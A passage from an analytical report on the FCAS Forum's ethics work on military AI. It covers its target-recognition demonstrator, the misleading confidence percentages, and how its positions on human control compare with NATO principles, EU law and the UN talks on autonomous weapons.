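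A civilian origin does not by itself make a standard unsuitable. The difficulties are clearer in the ten principles that Koch (2023) presented to the panel in *Value-Based Engineering und Standardisierung von KI im Bereich Verteidigung*. One requires organisations to publish their ranking of values, but armed forces keep much about their targeting secret. Another requires honest and open cooperation with those affected, including critics. Organisations cannot invite the people who will one day live near a target, though lawyers and aid organisations could speak for them. Under a third, organisations should avoid outside services that they cannot access or control, but FCAS would have connected systems from many companies in three countries. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) had themselves named responsibility in such networks as a challenge for the method, along with measuring how ethical a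 system is.

Deep learning systems are also hard to certify. Koch explained in his slides that developers of conventional software define what the program should do and then demonstrate that it does so. With deep learning, they can hardly specify the desired behaviour in detail and soon can no longer understand how the model works. Faulty training data can do as much damage as a programming error, but developers have no equivalent for data of the small, separate tests they use to find programming errors. Koch concluded that certifiers would mainly have to examine the development process, including ethical and legal compliance. Such a certificate would show that the engineers had worked carefully, but not how often the finished system makes errors such as mistaking a lorry for a launcher.

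### Can software apply the rules?

In October 2022 the panel asked whether an AI had to understand a legal rule or only behave in line with it. Koch (2022) had addressed this question a few months earlier in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*. He held that only people can be responsible, so he called a system good if it encourages people to use it in a morally acceptable and effective way.

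He wanted two kinds of assistance for this. "Reflective" assistance would help users judge whether the picture in front of them is reliable, since sensors fail, algorithms show objects that do not exist, and enemies feed in false data. "Normative" assistance would help them check a decision against the rules of engagement.

Drawing on comments by the lawyer Tassilo Singer, Koch argued that programmers can translate some of these rules into code. A no-fly zone is a simple case. The duty to distinguish combatants from civilians is harder to code, and he suggested a probability threshold below which the software could not classify a target as a combatant or attack it automatically. He excluded proportionality from the rules that can be coded because it calls for a value judgement.

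Koch himself acknowledged that a threshold might imply it was acceptable to attack two civilians in every 100 attacks. He still proposed to start with software for the simple rules and let it take over more as operators came to trust it. Measured error rates would be a better guide than trust, because operators may trust a system for years before they meet a case it gets wrong.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

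Koch and Grohs wanted the simulator to reveal the ethical requirements that AI raises and to familiarise users with AI. Next to these aims they wrote "value elicitation process?", which suggests they hoped to use the simulator for the early steps of IEEE 7000. Stakeholders who had tried to identify a target under pressure would have a better idea of what to demand. Fraunhofer FKIE also hoped the project would lay foundations for the later certification and ethical approval of FCAS.

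The user plays the operator of an uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of the main force and looks for enemy air defence vehicles. Civilian buildings and similar-looking trucks make the search difficult. In the version that the organisers presented in October 2021, the user had to assess as many vehicles as possible before the enemy shot the aircraft down.

FCAS Forum's *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (2021), the slides for the April meeting, shows a first sketch with buttons marked "Engage" and "Ignore". The October slides, which have the same title, show a mock-up with the choices "Confirm", "Reject" and "Investigate". This was a considerable improvement because the user now judged an identification instead of ordering an attack, and could ask for more information when unsure. The developers had version 1.0 ready in October 2022 and version 2.0 in March 2023, but neither the minutes nor the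 slides describe what changed between them.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) described the program at a conference on explainable AI, which tries to make the workings of AI models understandable. The user watches a simulated video from an Airbus pilot training system. Airbus's recognition software marks the vehicles it identifies as air defence systems, using a neural network to extract features from the picture and a second algorithm to classify them. The user selects a marked vehicle, sees an explanation beside the video, and then confirms the detection, rejects it or marks it for further investigation.

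The explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the picture of the vehicle. The Fraunhofer researchers had no access to the inner workings of Airbus's model, so they used LIME, a method that does not need it. LIME alters parts of an image many times, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The heatmap highlights the parts that influenced the output most.

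Such a heatmap can expose some mistakes. If it highlighted the road instead of the vehicle, the operator would have good reason to reject the identification. But it shows only what the software relied on, not whether the identification was right. If the software mistook the crane on a construction truck for a missile launcher, the heatmap might highlight the crane as clearly as it would a real launcher. An operator also needs time to interpret the colours, and a pilot may have only a few seconds.

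Koch's 2022 plan was more ambitious. Users would perform the task with and without AI so that researchers could compare the two. They would also see which sensor had been decisive and check a target against the rules of engagement. Osswald and colleagues describe none of these functions. Their program records users' reactions, but they reported no results from users, and neither they nor the Forum published error rates for the software or for people working with it.

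The trial therefore showed that the team could build a working interface, and it gave the panel a concrete example to debate. It did not show that explanations help operators catch the AI's mistakes. According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, participants had already asked in October 2021 whether the tool would reduce errors or create new ones. Koch's comparison with and without AI could have answered that question.

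In March 2023 Koch and Grohs proposed extending the demonstrator to the combat cloud and collecting feedback from the German air force. In a separate project, another Fraunhofer institute and the sensor company HENSOLDT later examined three uses of AI in reconnaissance and surveillance. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025) announced the project's conclusion that responsible military use was possible.

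### What does "83 per cent" mean?

The mock-up of October 2021 gave each of four suspected launchers a percentage, ranging from 62 to 83. The panel could not agree on what an operator should do with these numbers. One participant warned that some observers would find 80 per cent high and others low. One legal point was that rules of engagement set no percentage and operators have to be sure. The operators' side replied that operators always decide on probabilities, even without AI, because fog, stress or haste can make certainty impossible.

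A percentage can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are targets. On average, the software finds 9.5 of the targets (95 per cent) and wrongly flags 49.5 of the other 990 vehicles (5 per cent). Only 16 per cent of the 59 vehicles it flags are targets. An operator who had heard that the software was "95 per cent accurate" and attacked every flagged vehicle would be wrong about five times out of six.

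This happens because targets are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, the same software would flag 475 of them and 25 vehicles that were not targets, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The percentages in the mock-up are different because they expressed the software's confidence about individual vehicles, but they can mislead in the same way. If developers adjusted these percentages on test images full of launchers, they will be too high where launchers are rare.

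More information helps a great deal. If a second sensor with the same error rates checked the 59 flagged vehicles, and its mistakes were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm about 9 targets and 2.5 other vehicles, so 78 per cent of the confirmed vehicles would be targets. This strongly supports the "Investigate" button and the developers' plan to add intercepted radar signals. But more than one in five confirmed vehicles would still be something else, and real sensors may fail together, for instance when an enemy decoy deceives both.

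Verbal categories would not solve the problem. Koch cited a scale used in military reporting, where "likely" covers everything from 30 to 90 per cent. On that scale, all four vehicles in the mock-up would have been "likely" targets, and so would a vehicle at 31 per cent.

The lawyers were therefore right not to rely on a percentage, because the same figure can mean very different things in different places. But the operator is still liable for a wrong decision, and the number on the screen cannot establish whether the vehicle is a target. If there is no second source and no time to look for one, an operator who has to be sure should reject the target. A system could make that the default by dropping a doubtful identification unless someone finds better evidence. The panel asked in October 2022 how the software should hand over to a person in cases of doubt, and the minutes record no answer.

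## How do these positions compare with NATO and EU principles?

In 2021, while the Forum was debating its white paper and planning its simulator, NATO adopted principles for military AI and the European Union passed a law that restricts funding for autonomous weapons. France and Germany also submitted a joint proposal on such weapons to talks at the United Nations. The EU law is binding, but it governs only which projects can receive EU money. Most of the other texts are political promises or advice.

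### NATO's six principles

In its 2021 strategy on AI, NATO committed itself and its member states to six Principles of Responsible Use, which cover AI of every type from development to deployment:

- *Lawfulness*: developers and armed forces follow national and international law, including international humanitarian law and, where it applies, human rights law.
- *Responsibility and accountability*: people use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply".
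- *Explainability and traceability*: AI applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent".
- *Reliability*: each application has "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testers check its safety, security and robustness within them.
- *Governability*: applications allow "appropriate human-machine interaction", and people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behaviour".
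- *Bias mitigation*: developers take steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data.

Neither this strategy nor the 2024 revision contains the phrase "meaningful human control". Suppose a commander sends a remote carrier to destroy any missile launcher in a certain area, and it finds and attacks one as programmed. Under the governability principle, someone must be able to deactivate the aircraft if it behaves in an unintended way. But this aircraft did what its designers intended, and the principle does not require anyone to have approved the individual attack. The commander who ordered the mission could supply the "clear human responsibility". Forum participants wanted a person to decide whether to use lethal force, which sounds stricter, but some thought that planning and rules of engagement could settle much of that decision beforehand.

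NATO calls its principles a "baseline" that does not change existing national and international obligations. It set up a Data and AI Review Board, with one nominee from each member state, to put them into practice. NATO expects the managers of its own AI projects to assess themselves periodically against the principles, while member states may use the board's tools "on a voluntary basis". The board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

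According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the board began writing a certification standard that February and was due to finish by the end of the year. NATO planned for the standard to cover the development process, not the finished product. In the 2024 revision, NATO kept the six principles and still listed standards, assessment templates and a testing network as desired outcomes. It also said that accountability in human-machine teams needed attention.

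The principles depend on the member states' willingness to apply them. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), published by the International Centre for Defence and Security, an Estonian think tank, argues that the second Trump administration has cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy in order to compete with China. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the agreed principles. They can no longer assume this, even though the change in American policy did not alter NATO's text.

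### What the EU recommends, exempts and refuses to fund

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published by the European Commission's expert group on AI in 2019, contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. ALTAI, the questionnaire that the Airbus engineers tried out, turns these into questions. The guidelines are voluntary and civilian. The European Defence Agency, through which EU countries cooperate on defence, nevertheless intends to adopt all seven requirements, according to its white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), which offers "food for thought" to governments and industry.

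The AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Lawmakers explained in the preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, that public international law was the "more appropriate legal framework" for such systems. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, as the law firm CMS points out in *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). Target recognition software used only in combat aircraft would fall outside the Act, but it might be covered if border guards used it too.

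The EU's clearest rule on autonomous weapons is a funding restriction in Article 10(6) of *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The regulation governs the European Defence Fund, which has about €9.5 billion for joint research and development between 2021 and 2027. The Fund may not pay for lethal autonomous weapons that carry out "strikes against humans" unless people can exercise "meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions". It may still pay for early warning systems and "countermeasures for defensive purposes". Member states can still develop the excluded weapons with their own money. France, Germany and Spain were paying for FCAS themselves, so the rule would have affected only the parts that also received EU grants.

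The wording became weaker during the negotiations. *The European Defence Fund* (Turek, 2024), a paper for the disarmament organisation Article 36, traced the wording to an amendment by the European Parliament. The Commission had mentioned autonomous weapons only in the preamble of its proposal. Parliament's first version required meaningful control over "selecting and attacking individual targets", human or not. The final text requires only the possibility of control and applies only to strikes against humans. All 27 governments voted for it, including some that had opposed the term "meaningful human control" in international talks.

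Applicants for funding begin with an ethics self-assessment. If their AI supports human decisions, the Commission asks in its guidelines how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects of the decision-making process". The Commission then screens proposals with independent experts, examines the sensitive ones more closely and must reject any it considers ethically unacceptable. ENAAT (2025), a network of campaigners against the arms trade, called the self-assessments a "box-ticking exercise" and complained that the checks lack transparency. NATO's project managers also carry out self-assessments, but the Commission can withhold funding.

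The European Parliament has gone further than the Fund, though its calls have no legal force. In 2018 it called for an international ban on developing, producing and using weapons that can carry out strikes without meaningful human control, and it referred back to that position in 2021. In 2022, as Turek notes, it pressed for negotiations on a "legally binding instrument that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons".

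### From Geneva to the Forum and back

Forum members also followed the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 the convention's 125 member states agreed on 11 guiding principles. According to the Forum's minutes of October 2021, the principles cover international humanitarian law, human responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and the interaction between people and machines, among other things. In the summary of its plan for autonomous systems, NATO promised to align with these principles as well as its own six.

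The minutes also summarise two positions from 2021. In April the French defence ethics committee advised France to renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons and to set conditions for partially autonomous ones. In June France and Germany proposed much the same to the UN talks. Under their proposal, states would commit not to develop, produce, acquire, deploy or use lethal weapons "operating completely outside a human chain of command and control". Other lethal weapons with autonomous functions would have to comply with international law, preserve human responsibility and remain under "appropriate/sufficient human control". States would also adopt safeguards against the risks.

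The Forum heard that many governments were converging on this combination of a ban and conditions, though some wanted no further rules and others wanted a legally binding ban. The convention works by consensus. In 2023 its members gave their expert group until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an instrument, without first deciding whether it would be legally binding. The United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

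| Text | Who holds control, and when | What it rules out | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCAS Forum discussions, 2019–2023 | A person makes the call to use lethal force; how late they must be able to stop an attack is open | Nothing | Nobody outside the project | No |
| NATO principles, 2021 and 2024 | A person is clearly responsible; someone can deactivate a misbehaving system | Nothing beyond existing law | NATO's project managers; member states if they wish | Political commitment |
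| EU expert group's guidelines, 2019 | People keep agency and oversight | No type of weapon | Developers themselves, using ALTAI | No |
| AI Act, 2024 | No rule for exclusively military AI | No military AI | Nobody, for exclusively military AI | Yes, but exempts military AI |
| European Defence Fund, 2021 | Meaningful control over selecting and engaging people must be possible | EU funding for weapons that lack it, with defensive exceptions | Applicants, then the Commission and independent experts | Yes, for EU-funded projects |
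| European Parliament resolutions, 2018–2022 | People have meaningful control over strikes | Calls for an international ban on weapons that lack it | Nobody | No |
| European Defence Agency white paper, 2025 | An operator oversees and can intervene, except in some urgent cases | No type of weapon | Certified specialists and testers | No |
| UN guiding principles, 2019 | People are responsible for decisions to use weapons | Nothing beyond existing law | Each state | Not legally |
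| French committee and Franco-German paper, 2021 | The paper requires a human chain of command and "appropriate/sufficient" control | Fully autonomous lethal weapons | Each state | No |

### How much would the bans forbid?

The Forum adopted no ban, although Germany was proposing one in Geneva and the organisers attached the Franco-German paper to the minutes. The proposed ban covers weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command, which few commanders would want, so its omission matters less than it might seem. A frigate's automatic missile defence is inside the chain because the commander switches it on, and a loitering munition that soldiers launch over a town to find a target by itself is arguably inside it too. The effect of the Franco-German proposal would therefore depend almost entirely on its conditions for the weapons it does not ban, and "appropriate/sufficient"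 control is no more precise than the Forum's own terms.

The Defence Fund's rule would exclude more, because it concerns control over selecting and engaging a target, and the decision to launch would not obviously be enough. A munition that hunts infantry could receive EU money only if its operator could exercise meaningful control over which people it attacks. The exception for defensive countermeasures, however, would probably cover the frigate.

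It is less clear how the rule applies to the SA-22 air defence truck in the Forum's simulator, because the regulation does not specify whether an attack that kills the truck's crew is a strike "against humans". If the phrase covers only weapons that aim at people, the EU could fund a drone that attacks such trucks without human control. Sauer also distinguished between attacks on people and attacks on objects, but wanted effective human control over both. The Forum's demand that a person decide whether to use lethal force would also protect the crew. The Forum's position is stricter than EU law on this point, but companies face no financial penalty for ignoring the Forum.

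None of these texts settles what happens when allies with different limits share a system, as FCAS's three partners would have done through the combat cloud. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asked whose threshold for lethal action applies when two allies run the same targeting cycle faster than people can review it. Oktenli argued that NATO has made its members' machines compatible but has not resolved whose authority they act under. He proposed that each state declare its threshold in machine-readable form before fielding a shared system. The software Koch wanted for checking targets against rules of engagement would need something similar to determine which country's rules to apply.

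### Did the Forum go further in engineering?

According to the FCAS Forum's minutes, Grohs told the panel in October 2020 that there was no ethical guideline yet on how far the system could take decisions away from the operator. He suggested letting it decide only at the lowest possible level, and perhaps building in interruptions that would deliberately challenge a decision. The organisers were already working with the draft of IEEE 7000. Two years later they had a simulator, while NATO was still setting up its review board. NATO's six principles include no method for working out what "appropriate human-machine interaction" requires of a pilot's display.

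By 2025 a European Defence Agency paper had proposed taking the method further. It criticised the lists of values from NATO, the EU and others for being abstract, omitting military concerns such as proportionality, and giving developers no help when values conflict. It recommended that all military AI systems follow the process in IEEE 7000, which the International Organization for Standardization has also adopted, with a certified value lead overseeing each system throughout its life. It also recommended compliance with the EU's seven requirements, which is hard to reconcile with its criticism unless those requirements serve only as a minimum.

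Some of the agency's requirements cover questions that the Forum left open. Displays should show operators who has control at every point in a mission. Designers should model situations in which the operator is the main backup, including when the operator is bored or tired or the connection is lost. For each risk, developers should choose measurements that show whether their countermeasures work. An engineer could use these requirements to design a test of what happens when a remote carrier's data link fails.

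The European Defence Agency's white paper, however, leaves the dispute over control unresolved. It calls meaningful human control one of the "most contentious areas" and accepts that some urgent operations may have no human in the loop if they have strict ethical guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms. The Forum's remaining advantage is that it had a simulator in which researchers could have tested whether such safeguards work.

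### Who influenced whom?

The clearest influence on the Forum came from the EU's expert group, whose ALTAI questionnaire the Airbus engineers applied to target recognition. The Forum also had some influence on EU work. A European Defence Agency paper included the FCAS white paper in its account of relevant work on military AI, and said that ALTAI and FCAS had made "commendable in-roads". It still called for a defence version of ALTAI, because a team that scores two out of five cannot tell from a self-assessment what it must change to score four.

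The agency's support for value-based engineering does not independently confirm that the Forum was right. Yvonne Hofstetter, who had already argued that the standard suited defence, co-wrote the white paper, and four Airbus employees wrote or contributed to it. The organisations had also been in contact before, as Koch and Grohs list a panel on the Forum at one of the agency's conferences in March 2022.

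The Forum had access to NATO's research organisation, but there is no record that it influenced NATO policy. Koch and Grohs list a briefing to the organisation's sensors panel in April 2021 and two contributions to its symposium that October. They also list a study of future military AI that the organisation began in May 2022, with the note "Verankerung der AG" ("anchoring of the working group"). But the research organisation does not make NATO's policy, and NATO's two AI strategies and its texts on autonomous systems and the review board do not mention the Forum. NATO attributes its principles to its members' approaches and to work in international bodies. NATO's influence on others is easier to trace, since Koch and Grohs quoted the 2021 strategy in their slides and the European Defence Agency copied NATO's definition of governability word for word.

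NATO, the EU and the Forum also all wanted people to remain responsible for what weapons do. This similarity could come from international humanitarian law, which already places duties on the people who plan and carry out attacks.
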